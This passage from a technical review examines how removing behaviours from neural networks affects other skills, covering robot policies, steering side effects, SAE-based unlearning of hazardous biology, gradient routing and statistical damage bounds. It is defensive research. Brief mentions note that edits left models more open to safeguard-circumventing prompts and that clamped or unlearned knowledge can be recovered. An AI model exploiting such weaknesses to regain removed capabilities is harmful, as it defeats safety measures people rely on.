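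Each of the ten edited policies was tested on all ten tasks, with 20 attempts per task. Five edits cut success on the target task to 15% or less, while the other tasks kept an average of 58% of their original success rate. Three edits failed to suppress their target task. The remaining two suppressed it but also reduced success on every other task to zero.

For each of the five partly selective edits, the researchers looked for the lowest strength that eliminated the target task, then tested the policy from new starting positions. The policy failed the target task in all 20 attempts under every edit, so the five edits would have looked equally good if only that task had been tested. Their effects on the other nine tasks differed greatly.

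| Task removed | Strength | Success kept on other tasks, average | Success rate on worst other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.75 | 78% | 35% |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 1.00 | 65% | 0% |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 1.00 | 65% | 0% |
| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 1.00 | 48% | 0% |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 1.25 | 4% | 0% |

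The cream cheese edit had almost no safety margin. At a strength of 1, it left the target task with a success rate of 15%, while the other tasks kept 64% of theirs. Raising the strength to 1.25 eliminated the target's remaining successes and nearly all success on the other tasks. The new starting positions probably didn't cause this drop, because results for the three edits that stayed at a strength of 1 hardly changed.

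Removing one task could damage a second much more than removing the second damaged the first. In a smaller experiment with four tasks, removing the middle-drawer task cut success with the wine bottle from 100% to 15%, but removing the wine-bottle task cut success with the drawer only from 100% to 70%. Overlap between two directions is symmetric, so it cannot explain this difference by itself.

Overlap also failed to predict which tasks would keep working. The weight differences for the ten tasks were nearly at right angles, with cosines between 0.003 and 0.018. Across 56 pairs of tasks, the rank correlation between overlap and damage was −0.03. A correlation would be hard to detect over such a narrow range, but the damage occurred even though the directions barely overlapped. In another set of tasks, which all involved putting an object in a basket, the average overlap was about the same,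 but success on the non-target tasks averaged only 5.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect that these tasks shared movements, but have not established this.

Some of the damage was general disruption. Subtracting a random direction of the same size also reduced success, from 100% to 75% at opening the middle drawer and from 95% to 40% at the two-step task with the top drawer and the bowl. The two-step task is fragile and may fail after almost any edit.

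Most of the damage was avoidable, at least for the middle-drawer task. When the researchers retrained the policy without that task, it succeeded in 96% of attempts at the other nine, compared with 93% for the original policy and 74% after subtraction. A method that updated the weights using examples of both the target and the other tasks reached 88%. The other tasks therefore did not depend on the drawer skill, and the losses came from how the researchers removed it.

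Removing several tasks together did much more damage than removing one. With two removed, average success on the others fell to 10%, and with three or more the policy failed at every task, even though the researchers had reduced the removal strength to compensate. The removal was also easy to undo. After 250 steps of retraining, the policy opened the middle drawer in 85% of attempts, while a policy that had never learned the task still failed every time.

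### Side effects of steering

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of steering methods. It compares 23 ways to make two Gemma-2 models bring a chosen concept into their answers. Nineteen of the methods change the models' activations, and the other four use prompts or further training. Its eleven measures of side effects cover areas including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and the handling of harmful requests.

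Any method that changed activations and expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused larger side effects on average. The average gave all eleven measures equal weight, which is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. The result held in more than 99.8% of them for both models, but in only about 90% when the weights heavily favoured a few measures. The ranking of methods also depended on the measure. In the larger model, the methods that did badly on most measures were not usually the ones that made the model refuse more harmless requests.

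Side effects often grew when the prompts were not in English. Yang and colleagues compared 13 methods on the smaller model, in English and in four other languages. Eleven of them reduced the relevance of answers more in the other languages than in English. HyperSteer raised the score for expressing the concept by about 0.8 on a two-point scale in both cases, but the loss of relevance, also on a two-point scale, roughly doubled, from 0.34 in English to 0.72 in the other languages.

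Nearly all the methods push a model *towards* a concept, so these figures do not estimate the damage from removing a unit. They are still a reason to compare removal with prompting the intact model to avoid the target behaviour. If the prompt works as well and does less harm, a developer needs another reason to remove the unit, such as preventing users from overriding the instruction.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, examined how well side-effect tests predict behaviour on unusual prompts. They distinguish three things that an intervention should preserve: general abilities, behaviour closely related to the target, and that related behaviour under altered or adversarial prompts. Four of their five methods add a direction, and the fifth removes one by projecting it out.

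In one experiment, researchers tried to make models answer from the prompt when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The related behaviour was answering from memory when the prompt supplied no information. The harder test added a distracting fact, such as the winner of the 1996 college basketball championship before a question about the 1994 one. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B with the removal method.

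| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt contradicts memory; correct answer follows the prompt | 35% | 55% |
| No information in the prompt | 49% | 46% |
| Distracting information in the prompt | 46% | 24% |

The first two results make the edit look precise, but the third shows a serious loss. Results were similar for all four steering methods and for the other three models. One likely reason is that relying on useful information and relying on irrelevant information depend partly on the same feature. If so, a more precise edit would not help.

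Goyal and Daumé found the same pattern when they tried to stop models from refusing harmless requests. With both the removal method and the steering methods, the models mostly continued to refuse plainly harmful requests but became more vulnerable to prompts designed to get around their safeguards. The refusals of plainly harmful requests persisted partly because the researchers had tuned the interventions to preserve refusals on similar requests.

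### Building a behaviour panel

A developer could combine these lessons in a *behaviour panel*, a fixed set of tests to run on every edited model. The panel would need four parts, because a test that detects one kind of damage can miss another.

The first part covers behaviour near the target. If the aim is to stop a model from reciting a private fact about someone, the nearby tests would cover public facts about the same person, the same kind of fact about public figures, and facts about other people with the same name. Each test should also have versions in other languages, with distracting information and with adversarial wording. These variations would have revealed the failure on the basketball question and the larger side effects of steering outside English. For the robot, the nearby tests are tasks that share objects or movements with the target. The developer should have the robot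 carry out each task in full, because small errors can accumulate as each movement changes the robot's next observation. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, an edit that ruined the policy raised its prediction error on recorded examples less than an edit that left a second task working.

Tests of rare skills should include a similar number of examples of each skill, however seldom users need it. ImageNet's test set has 50 images per class, which was enough for Hooker and colleagues to detect uneven losses by averaging over 30 classifiers. A random sample of 1,000 images would contain only about one per class. If a developer runs hundreds of these tests, about one in 20 of those on undamaged skills will fail by chance at the usual significance level, so the developer should repeat every failed test on new examples.

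*Disposition* tests measure what a model tends to do when no answer is clearly right. They are needed because a model's behaviour can change while its accuracy stays the same. If half of all share prices rise, a model that guesses "rise" 50% of the time and one that guesses it 62% of the time will both be right about half the time. Fafuła found the difference by counting the guesses. Other tests could measure how often a model takes a risk, agrees with the user, asks for more information or acts without permission. Asking the opposite question as well makes the results easier to interpret. If an edited model says "yes" more often to both "Will the price rise?" and "Will the price fall?", it has become more agreeable rather than more optimistic.

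The last part is an *open comparison*, which looks for changes that nobody thought to test. Hooker and colleagues' search for images on which classifiers disagreed is a good model because it needs no correct answers. For a language model, it could work as follows:

1. Collect a large and varied set of texts, with enough from each language, subject and format to include the rare ones.
2. Run the original and edited models on the same texts and measure how much their predictions for each next word differ.
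3. Do the same for the original and a sham edit, to find out how much difference the tools cause.
4. Read the passages where the edited model differs most beyond that level, and look for what they have in common.
5. Write a test for each suspected change and run it on new texts.

The developer should also compare longer answers from the two models, since changing one word can alter everything after it. Pope and colleagues' method, which uses a language model to describe how two sets of answers differ, would make this practical for thousands of prompts.

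An open comparison could have revealed edited Qwen's much longer time horizons, which none of Fafuła's registered predictions mentioned. It would probably have exposed the faulty chat template too, because the edited model's answers would have differed even on prompts far from the target. Finding the cause would still have required checking the files. But an open comparison can miss whatever its designers left out. For example, a set of texts without investment decisions might never have revealed the optimism. A result that shows no differences also has statistical limits.

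## Do smaller or learned units do less damage?

Removing something finer than a whole neuron, such as part of its activation range or a latent learned by an SAE, usually does less harm to other behaviour. But much of the benefit comes from intervening only when the target is present. No choice of unit helps if the network depends on the same feature for both wanted and unwanted behaviour.

### Suppressing part of a neuron's range

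Haider and colleagues found that a polysemantic neuron's activations for each concept often form a bell-shaped cluster that overlaps little with its clusters for other concepts. Their method, NeuronLens, zeroes the neuron only when its activation is within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the target concept. If a neuron averages 50 on sport, with a standard deviation of 4, and 80 on science, removing sport zeroes values between 40 and 60 and leaves most of the science activations unchanged.

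Some clusters do overlap, and a fixed range then removes other concepts' activity too. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, propose a graded alternative called *attenuation via posterior probabilities* (APP). For an activation x within the target's range,

share removed = p(x | target) / (p(x | concept 1) + p(x | concept 2) + …),

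where p(x | concept) measures how often the neuron takes values near x on that concept, and the sum includes the target. Suppose the value 50 has a density of 0.03 on sport, 0.01 on business and zero on the other topics. APP then removes 75% of the activation, reducing it to 12.5.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared these methods on the neurons of two language models and on SAE latents, using five labelled text datasets. They measured the accuracy lost on the target concept minus the average accuracy lost on the other concepts. They also measured the rise in *perplexity* (e raised to the average prediction loss per word) as a sign of general damage. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B on news topics and encyclopedia categories, with an SAE of about 65,000 latents.

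| Units and method | News: accuracy gap, points | News: rise in perplexity | Encyclopedia: accuracy gap, points | Encyclopedia: rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, always zeroed | 9.6 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 10.9 |
| Neurons, zeroed within range | 8.1 | 1.0 | 16.8 | 0.7 |
| Neurons, APP | 34.7 | 0.4 | 11.3 | 0.1 |
| Latents, always zeroed | 60.2 | 4.8 | 27.5 | 3.9 |
| Latents, zeroed within range | 58.7 | 0.5 | 25.2 | 0.4 |
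| Latents, APP | 60.1 | 0.2 | 39.9 | 0.1 |

Restricting neuron removal to a range cut general damage to about a sixteenth and barely changed the accuracy gap. APP did even less general damage, though this may be partly because it seldom removes the whole activation. On the encyclopedia categories, APP separated the target from the other concepts less well than zeroing the neurons did.

Latents were clearly better than neurons only with a partial method. With APP, latents did better in 38 of 40 comparisons, but when the researchers zeroed the units completely, latents did better in only 19 of 40. For parts of speech, completely zeroing latents reduced accuracy on the other concepts as much as on the target. This may be partly because the researchers zeroed the most active latents, many of which have general functions. In a smaller SAE, about 18% of the 80 most active latents were the same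 for all four parts of speech, compared with about 38% for neurons.

APP also depends on the list of concepts and treats them all as equally common. Suppose an activation has a density of 0.3 on the target and 0.1 on everything else. With two equally common concepts, there is a 75% chance that the target is the source. If only one text in 100 concerns the target, the chance is 0.003/(0.003 + 0.099), or about 3%, but APP would still remove 75% of the activation. A developer could correct this by using realistic frequencies in the formula.

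### Clamping latents only when they matter

An early attempt to remove hazardous knowledge with SAE latents had large side effects. In 2024, Farrell, Lau and Conmy *clamped* latents linked to hazardous biology, setting each to a fixed negative value wherever it was active. SAEBench's unlearning test does the same. The method did worse than RMU, which retrains a model so that hazardous texts produce random activations.

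A latent linked to hazardous biology can be active on one or two words of a harmless text, and static clamping acts on those words too. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, add a check on the whole text:

1. Choose latents with high average squared activation on the forget set compared with the retain set.
2. For each retain text, calculate the share of words, or parts of words, on which at least one chosen latent is active.
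3. Set a threshold that 95% of the retain texts stay below.
4. If a new text exceeds the threshold, clamp all the chosen latents throughout it. Otherwise, change nothing.

They tested the method on an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. They selected questions the way SAEBench does, so the original model scores 100%. For each method, the table gives the setting that made the model forget the most while keeping at least 99% accuracy on unrelated questions.

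| Method | Accuracy on hazardous biology | Accuracy on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% |
| Static clamping | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Clamping after a check on the whole text | 29.6% | 99.3% |

All three methods caused nearly the same measured collateral loss, so the benefit of the check appears as more forgetting. Guessing would give 25% on the hazardous questions. The result agrees with the geometric argument for conditional interventions, which do no damage on inputs they do not change.

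The unrelated questions were an easy test for this kind of method, because few questions about history or geography resemble hazardous biology. Accuracy fell in only one of the four unrelated subjects, dropping to 97.6% in human ageing, the closest to biology. Harmless questions about viruses or vaccines would be a harder test, since they are more likely to exceed the threshold.

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It!*, found a larger side effect with another conditional method. When any of ten latents linked to hazardous biology exceeded a threshold, they clamped a different latent that an automatically generated label linked to refusal. Accuracy fell from 58.6% to 27.2% on hazardous questions and from 57.1% to 53.5% on unrelated ones. RMU reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to 31.5% without measurably reducing it on the others.

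Khoriaty and colleagues score each method by multiplying the share of unrelated ability it keeps by the share of hazardous ability it removes, counting only accuracy above chance. Their latent method scores 0.88 × 0.94, or about 0.82, and RMU scores 1 × 0.81, or 0.81. The latent method therefore scores higher even though it removed 12% of the model's unrelated ability above chance. A developer who would accept at most a 5% loss of unrelated ability would choose RMU.

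Neither clamping method changes the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the clamp and recover the knowledge.

### Does a larger dictionary help?

An SAE with too few latents may combine unrelated features in one latent, so a larger *dictionary*, or set of latents, should allow more selective removal. Hatua and colleagues tested this by making models forget one invented author at a time. They trained SAEs of five sizes on every layer of four models, then suppressed between 50 and 500 of the latents that were most active on the target author relative to the other authors. The table gives the average forget-retain ratio for three of the sizes. It also gives the overlap between the latents active on the forget set and those active on the retain set, where 0 means no shared latents and 1 means identical sets.

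| Model | Ratio, 4K latents | Ratio, 16K | Ratio, 64K | Overlap, 4K | Overlap, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.17 | 2.03 | 0.885 | 0.995 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 2.62 | 3.48 | 0.972 | 0.455 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 4.32 | 5.52 | 0.899 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 4.35 | 6.06 | 0.909 | 0.739 |

Larger dictionaries helped the two largest models most but slightly reduced the ratio in the smallest model. Hatua and colleagues suggest that a large dictionary helps only if the model keeps the relevant features reasonably separate. The overlaps mostly fit this explanation, but in Llama both the overlap and the ratio rose between 4K and 16K latents, with the overlap going from 0.909 to 0.953. The overlap figures cover the 2,048 latents with the strongest preference for the target, which is half of the smallest dictionary but only 3% of the largest. Layer choice also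 mattered, but no part of the network was consistently best.

Reconstruction error may explain some of the improvement. Hatua and colleagues replaced each activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, so anything the SAE failed to reconstruct was lost on both the forget set and the retain set. Suppose suppressing the latents adds 0.50 nats on the forget set and 0.05 on the retain set. If poor reconstruction adds 1 nat to both, the forget-to-retain ratio is 1.50/1.05, or 1.4. If a better dictionary reduces that error to 0.10 nats, the ratio rises to 0.60/0.15, or 4, even though the latents are no more selective. The ratios close to 1 for the smaller dictionaries in GPT-2 Large would fit this explanation.

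Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) found in *Neuralyzing the Trace* that replacing activations with reconstructions lowered performance on retained text even before they removed any feature. They therefore subtract only the chosen latents' contributions from the original activation, which preserves the part the reconstruction misses.

They also explain why ordinary SAE training is poorly suited to narrow targets such as one person's details. Training reduces the total reconstruction error, and most of the variation in the activations is background that comes from general properties of the text. In one layer of a Qwen model, the three main directions of background variation had 329 times the energy, or average squared size, of the three main directions left in the forget data after the background was removed. By that measure, reconstructing another 0.3% of the background reduces the error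 as much as reconstructing the entire target.

SCALPEL adds a second goal to SAE training. It generates paraphrases of the facts about each author, then trains the SAE to produce similar latents for texts about the same author and different latents for retained text. In tests on three model families, it substantially outperformed standard SAEs and was competitive with methods that retrain the weights. Choosing a training goal that suits the removal task may therefore help more than adding latents.

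### Removing gender from a classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced SHIFT, a method for removing an unwanted cue from a classifier. In the main experiment, as Shi and colleagues describe it, the researchers started with a classifier trained, like SAEBench's biased probe, only on male professors and female nurses, so it often failed on female professors and male nurses.

In Pythia-70M, the researchers identified 67 latents that contributed to the classifier's decisions. A person looked at what activated each one and zeroed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. In Gemma-2-2B, the person zeroed 43 of 46. The table gives the percentage accuracy for the worst-performing of the four combinations of gender and profession.

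| Intervention | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Zero the same number of random latents | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Zero the latents chosen by a person | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| Zero latents chosen using balanced data | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Replace neurons chosen using balanced data with their means | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Zero the latents chosen by a person, then retrain the classifier | 89.0 | 92.9 |
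| Train a new classifier on balanced data | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The person's choice of latents clearly mattered, but the researchers did not match the random latents to the chosen ones for activity. Most SAE latents are inactive on any given text, so zeroing 55 random ones may change almost nothing. The comparison with neurons is also imperfect because the researchers zeroed the latents but replaced the neurons' activations with their averages. They did not test the simpler method of finding a gender direction from labelled examples and projecting it out.

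Retraining raised accuracy in Gemma from 50.0% to 92.9%, so the edited activations still contained the information needed to recognise professions. Much of the error came from a classifier that had learned to use the old activations. This resembles the damage that unfamiliar activations cause in later layers, and brief retraining might repair some of that damage too.

The choice of dictionary also affects this edit. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated it with a specialised SAE designed to capture rare concepts, and found worst-group accuracy 12.5% higher than with a general one. Both experiments tested only a classifier attached to the language model. Ablating the same latents while the model generates text could have much wider effects, since gender matters for pronouns, names and many facts about people.

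### What the latents miss

An SAE can pass an editing test without having learned the network's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values. On RAVEL, a test that changes one fact about a city and checks that others stay the same, these SAEs scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary ones.

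Keeping the directions close to their starting values still allowed a lot of learning. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so it could have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to that value. Unrelated directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions, the scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, not far above the roughly 0.5 that an edit with no effect would receive. Learned directions therefore help, but a good RAVEL score is weak evidence that a latent matches one of the network's own features.

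Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. In a real model, a rare target such as one person's address may also have no latent of its own.

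A latent with a clear label can also carry a second feature through *absorption*. Suppose w₁ is the direction for "begins with S" and w₂, at right angles to it, is the direction for the word "short". Every occurrence of "short" has both features. SAE training penalises latent activity, so it favours representing the word with one latent in the direction w₁ + w₂ over using two separate latents. The "begins with S" latent then does not activate on "short", and the reconstruction is still perfect. But ablating the "short" latent removes both features, even though their directions don't overlap.

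Shi and colleagues report an example of absorption in Gemma-2-2B. A latent that responded to words beginning with S did not activate on "short". Zeroing the latent for "short" reduced the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the wrong letters, by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Removing the first-letter direction from the "short" latent eliminated this effect. Across a range of SAEs, absorption became more common as dictionaries grew, so a larger dictionary can reduce one cause of collateral loss while increasing another.

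SAEs also leave part of each activation unexplained. A linear formula could predict between 15% and 72% of this part's variation from the original activation, depending on the SAE, so the part is not just noise. *Sparse Feature Circuits* found that deleting the unexplained part of the residual stream severely disrupted the model. If a developer subtracts only the target latents, any target information in the unexplained part remains. If the developer uses the full reconstruction instead, the edit also discards anything in that part that other behaviours depend on.

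### Erasing objects from images

In image generators, latents that detect a concept well can be poor tools for removing it, and the damage is visible. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAEs for erasing objects such as horses. The original methods find an object's latents and push them to negative values, which goes beyond removal. Between 43% and 61% of the resulting images contained artifacts, such as grey blobs, compared with 1% to 2% of images from the unedited generators.

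The push often produced activations far from those the generator normally computes. At typical strengths, 45% to 100% of the edited activation vectors had lengths outside the original range. Weaker pushes left some of the objects visible.

Cassano and colleagues then used the same latents only to locate the object. At each marked position, and usually at its immediate neighbours, they replaced the activation vector with one copied from an unmarked part of the same image. The table compares the two approaches. An object counts as erased if a classifier no longer recognises it.

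| SAE | Images with artifacts, pushing latents | Images with artifacts, copying | Objects erased, pushing latents | Objects erased, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0% | 16.3% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| G-SAE | 43.1% | 22.5% | 78.1% | 94.0% |
| SAE for SDXL Turbo | 61.0% | 8.0% | 13.9% | 14.4% |

Copying caused fewer artifacts with all four SAEs and usually erased about as many objects. It also preserved artistic style better in the three cases where the researchers could measure this. For SAEmnesia, style recognition accuracy rose from 88.5% to 98.0%. Most of the damage therefore came from the replacement values rather than from a failure to find the object. With SDXL Turbo, however, neither approach erased many objects, so reducing artifacts alone does not make an edit useful.

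The artifact counts came from a vision-language model and probably understate the difference between pushing and copying. On 150 images, a majority of human judges saw artifacts in 90.7% of those made by pushing SAEmnesia's latents and 10.0% of those made by copying. The model's figures for the same images were 39.5% and 14.0%. But copying did not make the erasure secure against adversarial prompts, which reduced the share of objects erased from 84.6% to 28.3% for SAeUron.

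### When both behaviours need the same feature

Smaller units can separate features that share a neuron, and better directions can reduce the damage from overlap. But if a model uses the same "parent" feature for answers about fathers and mothers, even a perfect latent for that feature would not let a developer remove the answers about fathers without harming those about mothers.

Several tests can help to distinguish a shared feature from overlap or a mixture of features.

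| Test | Overlap or mixed features | Shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| Project out the direction on inputs that lack the target feature | Other behaviour can suffer | Other behaviour is largely unaffected |
| Use finer units, with the same effect on the target | The other loss shrinks | The other loss remains |
| Copy the unit's value from an input with a different value of the feature | Other answers change in ways unrelated to the feature's meaning | Other answers change as the feature's meaning predicts |

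The most direct test is to copy neuron values from one prompt to another. Liu and colleagues found neurons for constellations whose removal also harmed answers about which continent a landmark is on. If those neurons represent location in general, copying their values from a prompt about a landmark in Asia to one about a landmark in Europe should make the model more likely to answer "Asia". If the two kinds of question merely share neurons, copying the constellation neurons' values should not consistently move the answer towards the other landmark's continent. Because mixed neurons could carry both signals, the experimenter should copy the separate parts of their activity if an SAE can identify them.

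No single test is conclusive. A loss that persists with finer units may mean only that the SAE failed to separate two features, as in absorption. Features can also be hard to separate because the properties they represent occur together in the data. Shi and colleagues describe a study of networks that analyse electrical recordings of the brain. Researchers clamped increasing numbers of SAE latents and compared the effects with random clamping. In some cases they could not suppress information about age without also suppressing signs of disease, or the reverse. The recordings may show some of the same changes with ageing and disease, in which case the entanglement would be partly in the data.

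Wang and colleagues trained their robot policy without the target, which gives different evidence from removing the target after training. A finished network may still rely on a feature that a retrained one would not need.

If the wanted and unwanted behaviours really do share a feature, the developer has to stop that feature from contributing to the unwanted behaviour. One option is to suppress the feature only in contexts where the unwanted behaviour occurs, which works if the wanted behaviour occurs in different contexts. Another is to change the connection from the feature to the components that produce the unwanted behaviour. If those components are shared too, some loss of the wanted behaviour may be unavoidable without retraining.

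### Training a part for removal

Ordinary training lets every example change almost any weight, so knowledge about a target becomes mixed with everything else. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed controlling where the network stores that knowledge. Depending on the example, their method blocks or reduces some of the gradients, which determine how the weights change, so that a chosen part of the network learns the target. Deleting that part after training removes the ability. They found that the ability became concentrated in the chosen part even when they applied the routing to only a limited subset of the data.

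*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a variant, selective gradient masking, that works as follows:

1. Reserve some of the network's weights for the forget set.
2. On examples from the forget set, run the whole network but update only the reserved weights.
3. On examples from the retain set, set the reserved weights to zero during the forward pass, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
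4. After training, set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The original method blocks gradients at the activations. This disturbs learning elsewhere, because the gradients for earlier weights pass through those activations. Some weights outside the reserved part can also still learn from the forget set. Selective gradient masking instead blocks updates to the weights themselves, so forget examples cannot change the retained part.

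The third step addresses a weakness of ablation in ordinary networks, which is that removing components can produce unfamiliar activations. The retained part has already trained without the reserved weights, so removing them should not cause this problem on the kinds of text in the retain set. Shared features are harder to deal with. If both sets cover general biology, the retained part can learn it from the harmless examples. But if a useful feature occurs almost only in the forget set, the reserved part will learn it, and the network will lose the feature when that part is removed. The retained part can also learn the target from forget examples mislabelled as retain examples.

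These methods work best from the beginning of training. Removing unwanted knowledge that a model already has is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move such knowledge within an existing *mixture-of-experts* model, which has many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each word to only a few of them. The method, REX, adds new experts for hazardous knowledge, trains the model to use them for that knowledge, and then deletes them.

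With gradient masking alone, the model still answered 68.4% of the hazardous questions correctly after the researchers deleted the new experts. Masking prevents the original experts from learning more but does not remove what they had already learned. REX therefore adds two mechanisms, one that removes hazardous knowledge from the original experts and one that directs hazardous text to the new experts. With either mechanism missing, accuracy after deletion was still 65.9% or 70.2%. The full method left less hazardous knowledge than any of these partial versions.

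Deleting the experts also removed knowledge of adjacent subjects. Further training designed only to suppress hazardous answers, without deleting any experts, left that knowledge in place. Losing the adjacent subjects may be part of the purpose if they would help someone rebuild the hazardous knowledge, but it is collateral loss for a student who needs them. The developer has to decide which subjects should be removable before training, because the labels on the examples determine what the removable part learns.

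## Can an upper limit be put on the damage?

A finite set of tests can miss some of the harm, whichever method a developer uses to remove a behaviour. Mathematics and statistics can put upper limits on unobserved damage, but the limits available for large models are not very informative about rare behaviour. Overlap between features sets a minimum loss that depends only on the geometry of one layer, but an upper limit must also cover any effect the change has through later layers, unless the developer works backwards from the model's outputs.

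### How far the outputs move

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how much two models' predictions differ. Language models predict text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the original model gives token x a probability of p(x) in some context and the edited model gives it q(x), the divergence in that context is the sum over all tokens of

p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x)).

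Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the original model gives them 90% and 10% and the edited model gives them 88% and 12%, the divergence is about 0.002 nats.

If the *mean* divergence is 0.002 nats per token, two steps lead to a limit on the change in whole answers.

1. Sample answers of 100 tokens from the original model and calculate the divergence at every token. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence between the two models' distributions of whole answers is the sum over the 100 positions, or 0.2 nats.
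2. By *Pinsker's inequality*, the probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most √(divergence / 2). Here that is √0.1, or 0.316.

An event can be anything an answer either does or does not do, such as recommending a particular drug. The probability of an event therefore changes by at most 31.6 percentage points, averaged over the tested prompts. The contexts must come from answers the original model generated, because divergence measured on web pages does not limit the change in the model's own answers.

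The limit is tighter for events that the original model never produces. Grouping answers by whether they contain the event cannot increase the divergence, so if the edited model produces the event with probability q, then ln(1/(1 − q)) ≤ 0.2 and q is at most 18%. That limit is still weak for something that never happened before. Lowering it to 1% would require reducing the mean divergence by a factor of twenty, to about 0.0001 nats per token.

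The limit also weakens as answers get longer. For 1,000 tokens, the total divergence is 2 nats, and Pinsker's inequality allows a change of 100 percentage points, which is no limit. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which works better for large divergences, lowers the limit to 93 points.

The mean divergence can be small even when a rare behaviour is severely damaged. If 0.1% of tokens have a divergence of 2 nats and the rest have none, the mean is still 0.002. A divergence of 2 nats is enough to reduce a token's probability from near certainty to 14%. If these tokens all fall in the same answers, the edit could ruin one answer in 1,000, perhaps every answer in Welsh, and leave the others unchanged. The limit of 31.6 points would still be correct, because it applies to the average over prompts.

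The mean is estimated from a sample. If a certain kind of prompt makes up one in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of including none of that kind. Since KL divergence has no maximum, the missing prompts could make the true mean higher than the measured one by any amount.

### No failures in n trials

Counting failures avoids the problem of a measure with no upper limit, because each trial can only pass or fail. If the true failure rate is r, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives an upper limit of about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The limit is about 0.3% after 1,000 trials without a failure and 0.03% after 10,000. At a rate of 0.03%, a model that answers a million requests could still fail about 300 times.

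The trials must be independent. A developer who tests 50 facts with 20 paraphrases each has 1,000 prompts, but if damage to a fact appears in every wording, those prompts provide little more evidence than 50 would.

Sampling one answer per prompt can also miss failures that the prompt produces only occasionally. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries produce harmful outputs only after 10,000 or more samples, and proposes a way to estimate the probability of such outputs with fewer samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate the growth of the largest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with up to 1,000 times as many queries. Such a forecast can reveal a risk that the 3/n limit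 does not rule out, but it is not itself an upper limit because it assumes that the pattern continues beyond the test.

### Testing for equivalence

Most edited models make some new errors and correct some old ones, so developers also need a limit on the net loss. A statistically insignificant difference does not provide one, because the test may have been too small, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out.

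In *equivalence testing*, the developer sets a tolerance, the largest difference they would accept, before anyone sees the results. The edit passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the tolerance. A developer concerned only about losses can use a *non-inferiority* test, which checks only whether the upper limit on the loss is within the tolerance.

Suppose the original and edited models answer the same 1,000 questions. The edited model gets 20 wrong that the original got right, and 20 right that the original got wrong, so the net change in accuracy is zero. Each question is scored −1, 0 or +1 for the change, and with 4% of the scores nonzero, their standard deviation is √0.04, or 0.2. The standard error of the average is 0.2/√1,000, or 0.0063. Multiplying by 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 1.04 percentage points on lost accuracy. The edit passes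 with a tolerance of 2 points and narrowly fails with a tolerance of 1.

Asking both models the same questions lowers the limit considerably. With separate sets of 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the limit would be about 2.9 percentage points.

A limit on the *net* loss does not limit the number of new errors. In the example, the same data allow a true rate of new errors as high as 2.9%, and all of those errors could concern one skill. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) shows that many more results can change than the net change in accuracy suggests. In 1,707 comparisons between compressed language models and their originals, the median share of questions whose result changed was about five times the median change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

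Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None had stated a numerical tolerance in advance. To help researchers plan a test, Singh gives the formula

number of questions = (2.49 × √d / m)²,

where d is the share of questions whose result changes and m is the tolerance. With d at 4%, a tolerance of 2 points requires about 620 questions and a tolerance of 1 point requires about 2,470. Difficulty matters less than one might expect. At a tolerance of 2 points, the typical requirement is 2,164 questions for MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but only 749 for the harder GPQA, because compression changed fewer results there.

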